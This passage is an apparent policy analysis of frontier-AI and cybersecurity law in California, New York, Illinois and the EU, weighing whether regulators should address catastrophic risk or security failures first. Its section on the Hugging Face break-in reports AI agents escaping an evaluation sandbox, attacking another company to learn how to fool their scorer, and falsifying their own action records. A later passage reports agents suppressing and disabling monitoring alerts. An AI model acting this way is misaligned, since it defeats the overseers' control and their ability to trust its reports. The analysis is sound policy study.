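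Under these laws, the regulated company writes the rule it must follow, unlike under an open standard of care or an itemised rule. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise less in its framework, because a promise to run a particular test before each release is easy to break, while a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. Publication partly counters this, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

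New York's wording is slightly stricter. The New York State Senate's text requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one.

Outsiders can also compare a developer's conduct with its promises. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covers an early example, in which a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 and OpenAI denied it. But only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under the law, so such an accusation has no legal effect unless the state acts on it.

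Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The dental practice could not learn from these reports whether its assistant's gateway is open. Developers don't have to publish a report on a model they use only internally, but large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment of internal use, normally every three months.

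### Protecting the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model elsewhere without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer cannot cancel the copy the way Salesloft cancelled Drift's tokens. Protecting weights takes ordinary security measures, such as logins, encryption, restricted access and a record of who copied what. Security rules and laws on catastrophic risk overlap most here.

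The state laws do little about the theft of model weights. A large developer's framework must describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the laws set no minimum standard for those practices. They also treat a theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that clause, a developer would not have to tell California that a criminal group had stolen the world's most capable model until the theft led to an injury or death.

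SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a broader definition that includes theft of model weights that causes property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not add to what the company must report.

The EU code is much more specific. Signatories have to decide which attackers they are defending against, including outside criminals and insiders, and match their security to those attackers. The code's measures include keeping a register of every device and place that holds the model's weights, encrypting the weights, and restricting who can access them. It also covers the risk that a model copies out its own weights, and recommends sandboxes as one precaution. An inspector could check much of this, as with the itemised security rules for banks and cloud providers.

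### Reports, audits and penalties

The laws differ most in how quickly developers must report and who checks their work. Illinois's SB 315 is the newest of the three state laws. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
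| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | Developer describes its own use of outside assessors | Same as California | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
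| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights.

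The state penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU maximum would be $300 million. The penalty sections also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer has to report incidents but faces none of these penalties if it doesn't.

Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois requirement as the first state mandate for independent safety audits of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is narrower. It requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and reports, and how good the developer's internal controls are. An auditor could therefore approve a company that had kept every promise in a weak framework. Still, the audit gives an outsider a reason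 to look at the company's unredacted records every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. That is fair for their definitions and frameworks, but less so for their rules on reporting incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's 72-hour reporting deadline a "marked departure" from California's.

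The public will see little of what developers report. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws and publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California and Illinois partly make up for this by protecting employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities.

New York also requires large developers to register their owners and contact details, and to share the cost of running the new office. Their payments reduce what the Department of Financial Services would need to take from its budget for supervising insurers. The department may still struggle to find enough specialists for both the office and insurance supervision.

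### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It sets firm requirements for the government's own computer systems and asks AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave CISA 30 days to release binding directives, as appropriate, to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. The agency issued Directive 26-04, with its three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws, eight days later.

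The order's section on models sets up a classified test of their hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Officials therefore can't use the order as authority to require licences, but Congress could still give them that authority.

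The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the voluntary scheme could leave gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The administration has evidently been willing to intervene outside the voluntary scheme, but the case gives other developers little idea of when it would do so again.

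The scheme considers only hacking ability, so a model excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify. A government test would also come too late to prevent an accident during development.

### Two proposals for stronger rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader legislation in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

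Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they regulate. Anthropic could afford such rules more easily than a small competitor. But a power to block training could also stop Anthropic's own work, so the company probably isn't requesting it purely to protect its business.

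The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much more drastic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the list of precursors would criminalize some of today's AI. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

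Both proposals address what developers may build, and could apply before anyone outside the company uses a model. Their main provisions would not require anyone to close a gateway or check a plugin.

### Moltbook and the ClawHub skills

Moltbook left its database open to anyone with a public key. SB 53 does not apply to Moltbook because the law covers only frontier developers, and there is no sign that the site trained a frontier model. The exposed data also included no model weights, and nobody has reported a death or a $1 billion loss. If a stranger had edited posts to mislead the agents reading them, and one of those agents had then caused a catastrophe, the developer of the frontier model behind that agent might have had to file a report, but Moltbook would not have.

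The security rules fit much better. Email addresses are personal data, so if the GDPR applied to Moltbook, Article 32 would have required it to protect them appropriately. Leaving out the database's access rules would be hard to defend. Article 33 would also have mattered, because outsiders did read the data. Moltbook could have argued that the researchers who reported the fault posed no risk, but it would have had to consider who else might have found it. The Cyber Resilience Act would probably not have applied, and the EU's itemised rules cover social networks but generally not very small ones.

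Koi found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, most of which tricked people into installing programs that stole their passwords. No frontier developer published the skills, people directed the campaign, and the agent's model did little or none of the harmful work. The state laws on catastrophic risk therefore do not cover these skills, despite their number.

Security rules reach the businesses harmed by such a skill more easily than the people who published it. A business that installed one and lost customers' data could face questions under Article 32, and larger digital businesses in the EU have a specific duty to detect or block malicious software. The Cyber Resilience Act does not normally make a marketplace responsible for what it lists. Pursuing the publishers is mainly a job for the police. Executive Order 14409 could help slightly, because it directs federal prosecutors to prioritize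 people who use AI to break into computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The third case involved a frontier developer and no human attacker. In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* summarises OpenAI's account. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, reached the internet and, partly by using stolen credentials, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

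Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had communicated with each other, although they were meant to be separated. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

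A mistake in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI first suggested that they broke into Hugging Face because it might hold the answers. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

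METR's counts are approximate because it relied heavily on AI agents to read around 1,300 very long records, and it warns that those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report marks every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions. OpenAI has also described a later compromise of its own systems, which METR did not investigate.

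Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI did not notice it until well after that, when the FBI had already been alerted, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, and OpenAI followed on 21 July.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Only California's law was in force in July. OpenAI is a large frontier developer, and its agents did two of the things on the catastrophic-risk list: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But SB 53 requires a report only for four kinds of "critical safety incident":

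| Reportable incident under SB 53 | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury | No reported death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No reported harm near the threshold | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt | No |
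| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour | Agents falsified some records during a hacking test | Arguable |

According to KQED, OpenAI had no duty to report because the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes OpenAI's kind of evaluation. This is right for the first three rows of the table but too broad for the last, the deception clause, which does not require injury. That clause excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

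OpenAI would still have good arguments. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, which a court might decide is not part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The falsifications were also small, so they may not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But hundreds of agents had just cooperated in a real attack on another company, which makes their attempts to hide what they were doing harder to dismiss. The clause needs a clearer definition if California wants developers to report cases like this.

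The deadline also depends on when the developer notices the incident. Suppose OpenAI had first connected the attack to its own agents on 18 July. If the incident was reportable, California's 15 days would have run until 2 August. New York's 72 hours, had they applied, would have ended on 21 July. Neither period would have started during the attack, because OpenAI did not know about it, and a shorter deadline does not help when a company's monitoring fails.

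The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, would most likely have covered the incident if it qualified as a serious cybersecurity breach. The code applies to such breaches when a signatory's model helps cause them, even if nobody is injured. One difficulty is that the agents ran on a mixture of models, including one that OpenAI had not released, and the AI Act mainly concerns models that companies supply in the EU. KQED reports that OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this does not establish which legal duties, if any, it was fulfilling.

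SB 53 has two other provisions that could apply without a reportable incident. One penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, which must cover the risks of using models internally. The other prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. Whether OpenAI broke either provision depends on what it had promised. Hugging Face could also have filed a report, because California accepts reports from the public. The state does not have to review them, however.

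Security law puts much of the burden on the victim. If the agents had reached personal data covered by the GDPR, Hugging Face might have had 72 hours to notify a regulator. KQED wrote in July that it was unclear whether the agents had taken any customer or partner data. OpenAI's duty under Article 32 of the GDPR concerns the personal data it handles, so it would not normally cover damage its agents do on someone else's servers.

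The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began two months after the attack. If it happened now, the maker of the flawed internal software might have to report the flaw, provided it supplied the software in the EU. But the duty applies only if there is evidence that a "malicious actor" exploited the flaw, and the Act's drafters were probably not thinking of an AI agent trying to pass a test.

### California's lawsuit

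State attorneys general turned to older, more general laws. On 3 August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated the state's consumer-protection laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026).

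California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the community, such as a factory that pollutes a river. An unfair-competition claim in California can be based on a breach of another law, so the suit could still rely on SB 53.

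Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

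*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

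According to Boone, OpenAI later disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did that by deceiving OpenAI during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and SB 53's deception clause would be easier to use than in the July case. The clause would still require a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The lawsuit shows that a state does not need an AI law to act against a frontier developer. But nuisance law is even less specific than Article 32, and a judge will not decide what OpenAI should have done until after the event. SB 53 at least required OpenAI beforehand to plan for models that circumvent oversight, although it let the company decide what the plan would contain.

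### Where the rules overlap

Laws on catastrophic AI risk and rules on security failures duplicate each other less than their shared vocabulary suggests. They overlap most in incident reporting and in protecting model weights, where the EU code calls for some of the same controls as ordinary security law. If a frontier developer's agent stole personal data from the developer's own systems and somebody was seriously hurt as a result, the developer might have to report to a data-protection authority, the EU and up to three states, with different deadlines. Each state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, but the executive order does not create one.

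| Kind of rule | Catches | Misses | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and data-protection rules for operators | Moltbook's exposed personal data; a business that loses customers' data through a ClawHub skill | Most home users; a developer's agents attacking another company | Breach reports under the EU code, if a model is involved |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaws now; unsafe defaults from December 2027 | Most hosted services, including Moltbook; marketplaces such as ClawHub | Cybersecurity duties in Article 15 of the AI Act |
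| State laws on catastrophic risk | Broken frameworks; misleading statements about catastrophic risk; very large harms; some deception by models | Moltbook; ClawHub; weight theft that injures nobody; perhaps the Hugging Face break-in | One another's frameworks and incident reports |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Weight theft; most likely the Hugging Face break-in | Moltbook; ClawHub; developers of smaller models | Ordinary access controls and encryption, applied to weights |
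| Executive Order 14409 | Weaknesses in federal systems, through CISA's directives; hacking ability in models that developers submit | Developers that decline to take part; accidents before a model reaches the government | Earlier voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Consumer-protection and nuisance law | Possibly the Hugging Face break-in, if California wins | Weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited or misrepresented | Bans on misleading statements in the state AI laws |

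## Which should come first: the arguments tested

The two sets of rules overlap so little that extra work on one does little for the other, so regulators have to choose where to start. The arguments about priority concern both the harms and what regulators can do.

### The case for starting with security failures

The simplest argument for regulating security failures first is that they are already causing harm. Thieves used Drift's tokens to copy records from many companies, but nobody has reported a mass death caused by an AI system. Dempsey made a similar argument in the online publication Lawfare in 2023, under a headline summary saying that AI's vulnerability to attack "is not futuristic". At a workshop the previous summer, Dempsey had asked whether the danger was only theoretical, and participants from industry and government all answered that it was real. Some added that attackers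 did not yet favour attacking the AI because digital systems had so many other weaknesses. Three years after the workshop, the Drift thieves still did not need to attack the model.

Regulators also know what causes most of these failures and can often check whether someone has fixed them. In the German notification experiment, owners who got a message were far more likely to correct a faulty setting than owners who got none. Researchers could not run the same experiment on catastrophic risk, because they cannot count the disasters that a published framework prevented.

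But a harm that is easy to measure may not be the one that matters most. An agency that reports how many gateways it has closed will look productive whatever happens to the larger risks. The argument is also weaker for some security failures, because an outside scan does not detect excessive access and prompt injection has no complete fix.

Another argument is that regulators already have the authority they need. Dempsey and 16 others signed a report that was hesitant to recommend sweeping legislation on AI security and instead called for agencies to explain how AI security fits into their existing rules. This is a good reason for agencies to start enforcing, but a weaker reason for legislators to focus on security, since they could leave that work to the agencies and pass laws on catastrophic risk, where authority was missing. Some gaps in security law do need legislation, though. For example,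 enforcing Article 32 of the GDPR will not make a non-commercial project change its Docker settings.

### Resilience and "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument against drastic rules on catastrophic risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they recommend "resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". Resilience here means the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They take catastrophe seriously, but would deal with it mainly by strengthening the things an attacker might target.

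Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay of May 2026, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives examples of measures that work whether or not the attacker uses AI. Hospitals, schools and power grids could get help finding their own weaknesses, and companies that make synthetic biological material could screen orders better. Restricting the release of powerful models, by contrast, depends on a single barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, soon catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in its tests of hacking ability, where two recent open-weight models performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

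Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair their systems, and that attackers can use a new ability at once, without waiting for organisations to adopt it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their first essay, objects to their reasoning from past technologies. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they may not stay gradual.

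The argument counts against only some AI laws. Narayanan and Kapoor object most to measures that restrict companies because of "anticipated harms" and bypass normal lawmaking. SB 53 went through a legislature and mainly requires disclosure, and Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency and auditing among the policies that both sides support. Their case is much stronger against the power to block training that Dario Amodei proposed, or against a ban on superintelligence. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, the argument does not extend to laws on AI's present harms, so it does not count against security rules either.

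### Severity and an invented example

People who would regulate catastrophic risk first usually argue from the size of the possible loss. Multiplying each loss by its probability makes the comparison explicit. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that the two rules cost the same to run.

Rule A addresses security failures. Without it, a country has 10,000 breaches a year that cost $200,000 each, or $2 billion in total. The rule prevents 20% of them, saving $400 million a year.

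Rule B addresses a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. It cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by 5%, for example from 1% to 0.95%. If the yearly chance is *p*, the expected saving is 0.05 × *p* × $1 trillion, or *p* × $50 billion. The two rules break even when this equals $400 million, or when *p* is 0.8%. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, they break even at 0.08%.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Rule B's expected yearly saving, $1 trillion loss | Rule B's expected yearly saving, $10 trillion loss |
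|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5 million | $50 million |
| 0.08% | $40 million | $400 million |
| 0.8% | $400 million | $4 billion |
| 2% | $1 billion | $10 billion |

A 0.8% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster adds up to about 7.7% over ten years. Someone who finds that plausible should prefer Rule B, and someone who finds it absurd should prefer Rule A.

Errors in the other numbers matter less, because researchers can narrow them down. If breaches cost half as much as assumed, the first break-even point falls from 0.8% to 0.4%. If Rule A prevents only 5% of breaches, it falls to 0.2%. A country could measure how many breaches the rule prevents by counting them before and after adopting it. It has no comparable way to measure *p*, and experts' estimates differ widely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AI researchers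 Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun judge the danger so differently that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.

Rule B's 5% reduction is almost as uncertain. If the rule cut the chance of catastrophe by only 1%, the break-even point would rise to 4% a year. Someone could therefore be very worried about catastrophe and still prefer Rule A if they think the available rules on catastrophic risk would achieve little.

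More facts about today's AI may not settle the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction), including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology but not on how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from its failures. Guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample, but the choice between Rule A and Rule B depends on the same unknowns.

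Better evidence about *p* would be valuable in itself. Narayanan and Kapoor call for reducing uncertainty to be a major policy goal, and that goal is a good argument for the disclosure duties in the state laws. Even if a law prevented no disasters directly, a legislature could learn from the disclosures whether it needed a stronger one.

### Losses that nobody can repair

The calculation treats one $1 trillion disaster as equal to five million breaches of $200,000, and few people would agree with that. A company that suffers a breach can usually replace its keys, compensate its customers and do better next time, but a large enough disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. Yampolskiy explicitly draws this contrast with cybersecurity in an argument that Koçak and colleagues analyse. Swoboda and colleagues likewise write that if superintelligent AI threatens human existence, humanity probably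 gets only one chance to respond correctly.

The irreversibility argument is strong for extinction, but the laws also cover much smaller events. An accident that killed 51 people would meet the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. It would be terrible, but society would recover and could change its rules afterwards, as it does after plane crashes. The argument therefore supports only the part of SB 53 that concerns the most extreme outcomes.

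Some security failures are as irreversible for the people they affect as extinction would be, though the losses are much smaller. The people whose home-access details an attacker took from Advanced could change their locks, but nobody can make a stolen medical record private again.

Mistaken rules can also do lasting damage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for caution about restricting AI by recalling that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software. It even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. But courts and officials eventually lifted most of those restrictions, so governments can correct a rule that goes too far. Because such a rule can be reversed, it is less dangerous than extinction, but this is little help in weighing it against a smaller disaster.

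### The first disaster has no earlier cases

A regulator that acts only on recorded harm cannot prevent the first disaster of a new kind. This is the main weakness of requiring observed harm, and it matters most when the first disaster would be very large.

On its own, though, this reasoning would justify precautions against any imaginable disaster, so regulators need some way to decide which unprecedented disasters to take seriously. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the current level of policy concern about existential risk should rest on "a correspondingly strong argument", and that one of the two leading arguments does not meet that standard.

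That argument starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so very capable AI systems with all sorts of goals would probably seek it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- power would help an AI system achieve its goals;
- the system would therefore try to gain power;
- it would try to gain so much that humanity permanently lost control.

Although the first claim is easy to support, the third is not. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, because other things matter too. An AI system might similarly value power without being willing to sacrifice humanity for it. Thorstad examines informal arguments and a mathematical one for the third claim and concludes that none establishes it.

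Thorstad's evidence includes an exchange in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was asked whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a long task. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents did harm outsiders in pursuit of a narrow goal, though this was far less serious than seizing control of the world.

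Thorstad's criticism also covers only one route to disaster, and does not address the possibility that a person might use AI to make a weapon or attack a power grid. A flawed argument for a danger does not make the danger unlikely. In the invented example, someone persuaded by Thorstad should lower their estimate of *p*, but the example does not show whether they should lower it below 0.8% or 0.08%.

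Smaller incidents can partly make up for the lack of past disasters. Aviation regulators, for example, investigate near misses as well as crashes. The July break-in was a near miss for loss of control, so it is reasonable to take that risk more seriously. SB 53's reporting duty is too narrow to cover many such cases.

### The time that laws take

Some people argue that catastrophic risk must come first because governments need years to prepare. *Radical Optionality* says that regulators built for slower technologies struggle to keep up, and that "delay carries its own risks", even though uncertainty makes waiting tempting. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) supports preparing governments for a broad range of outcomes before anyone knows which will occur. It finds the case compelling for anyone who accepts a few assumptions. This argument also rests partly on a forecast, because one of those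 assumptions is that there is a real possibility of AI changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did, within the next ten years.

AI models' hacking ability can improve quickly while a law takes effect. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

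The Cyber Resilience Act became law in 2024 and applies in full from December 2027, about three years later. If the faster trend held for three years, the length of these tasks would double more than seven times, growing roughly 200-fold. Such trends often change course, so this figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Still, if legislators wait until a model is clearly dangerous, several better models will probably have replaced it by the time they write the rules.

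But the example comes from a security law, and security rules need years of preparation too. Slow lawmaking is a reason to start early on any rule that requires new legislation, whichever harm it addresses. Agencies that already have authority can move much faster, as CISA did after the June executive order.

A legislature that acts early also risks mistakes, because it has to define dangerous models before it knows which features make them dangerous. The state laws, for example, rely on computing power to define them. An early mistake does less harm in a law that collects information and is easy to amend than in one that bans a technology.

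### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Another objection is that dramatic warnings about the future draw attention away from the harm AI does now. A *Nature* editorial made this claim in 2023, and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made it in a 2024 interview.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then compared the groups' concern about each kind of risk.

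Reading headlines that warned of catastrophe increased participants' concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. This is evidence against the argument that such warnings crowd out other worries. Participants were also much more worried about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about future catastrophes.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple account of distraction, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide. They are weaker evidence about regulators, because an agency with ten inspectors cannot send all ten to both jobs, even if people can worry more about both kinds of risk at once. Officials also hear from lobbyists, legislators and journalists for years, which reading some headlines in an experiment does not reproduce. The present harms in the university's account do not include open databases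 or stolen keys, so the experiments may provide little evidence about security failures in particular.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI as if it were human, interprets the result the same way. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

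New York could provide a better test. If the Department of Financial Services did fewer cybersecurity inspections after its office for frontier models opened, while similar agencies elsewhere did not, that would be evidence of distraction among regulators, where it matters most. A single department could have other reasons for inspecting less, but counting inspections would be more informative than asking people how worried they are.

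### Four ways attention might shift

Swoboda and colleagues examine the distraction claim as a formal argument. One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, so it is not a neutral source, but its reasoning is easy to check. In its reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
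2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It helps AI companies focus public discussion on the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

A second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment has grown, for example, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were executives in other industries, who usually played down the dangers of their products.

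Their evidence on the fourth effect is out of date. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 while signing several on present problems such as deepfakes. California and two other states have since enacted laws on catastrophic risk, so politicians do now write laws about future AI. It is less clear that security suffered as a result, since the EU's reporting duties for makers and CISA's three-day deadline also came in 2026.

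Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported", but they allow that there may be some distraction and some real trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training data might help with present harms and do nothing about existential risk. Their conclusion is a fair reading of the evidence up to 2024, but that evidence can't rule out distraction, because nobody seems to have tracked how regulators spent their time.

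### Whether the choice is false

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the American law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) reject the question of which should come first, arguing that many measures serve both purposes. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can reveal both offensive output and dangerous knowledge. Legal liability encourages companies to be careful in general. The professors also argue that each concern brings supporters to AI regulation, while quarrels between the two camps make any law less likely.

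The present harms they discuss are mainly discrimination, loss of privacy and job losses. The controls for security failures and catastrophic risk overlap at least as much, though the shared ones are more ordinary, such as logins, limited access, sandboxes and protected logs. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A company that removes old keys therefore makes both human thieves and runaway agents less dangerous.

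Suppose that, in the invented example, Rule A also cuts the chance of the $1 trillion disaster by 1%. At a yearly chance of 0.8%, this adds $80 million to Rule A's expected savings. The break-even point rises from 0.8% to 1%, because Rule B now has to make up for that extra benefit. Shared controls therefore make security rules somewhat more attractive, but regulators still have to choose which risk to address first, because testing whether a model can help design a pathogen takes different work from setting password rules or finding malicious plugins.

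New York's new office and its cybersecurity inspectors will probably compete for the same specialists, because someone who can judge whether a developer's sandbox is secure could also judge whether an insurer's AI agent is secure. Tokson and colleagues are therefore too optimistic about staffing when they see "little reason to think" that work on one category of risk will interfere with work on another.

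Legislative time is also scarce, at least in Washington. In their second Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an American government weakened by decades of accumulated procedures and ways to block action. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps want. If Congress passes only one AI law in several years, its contents matter a great deal. These conditions also hurt Narayanan and Kapoor's own approach, because resilience requires money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can order restrictions.

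The EU, on the other hand, passed the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act in the same year. A single bill can also cover both subjects. *Big Bang, Low Bar* recommends addressing short-term and long-term risks together, partly to avoid inefficient specialisation. A joint inspection team might achieve this at the Department of Financial Services, although its members would still have to decide what to inspect first.

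### A hardened network for $168

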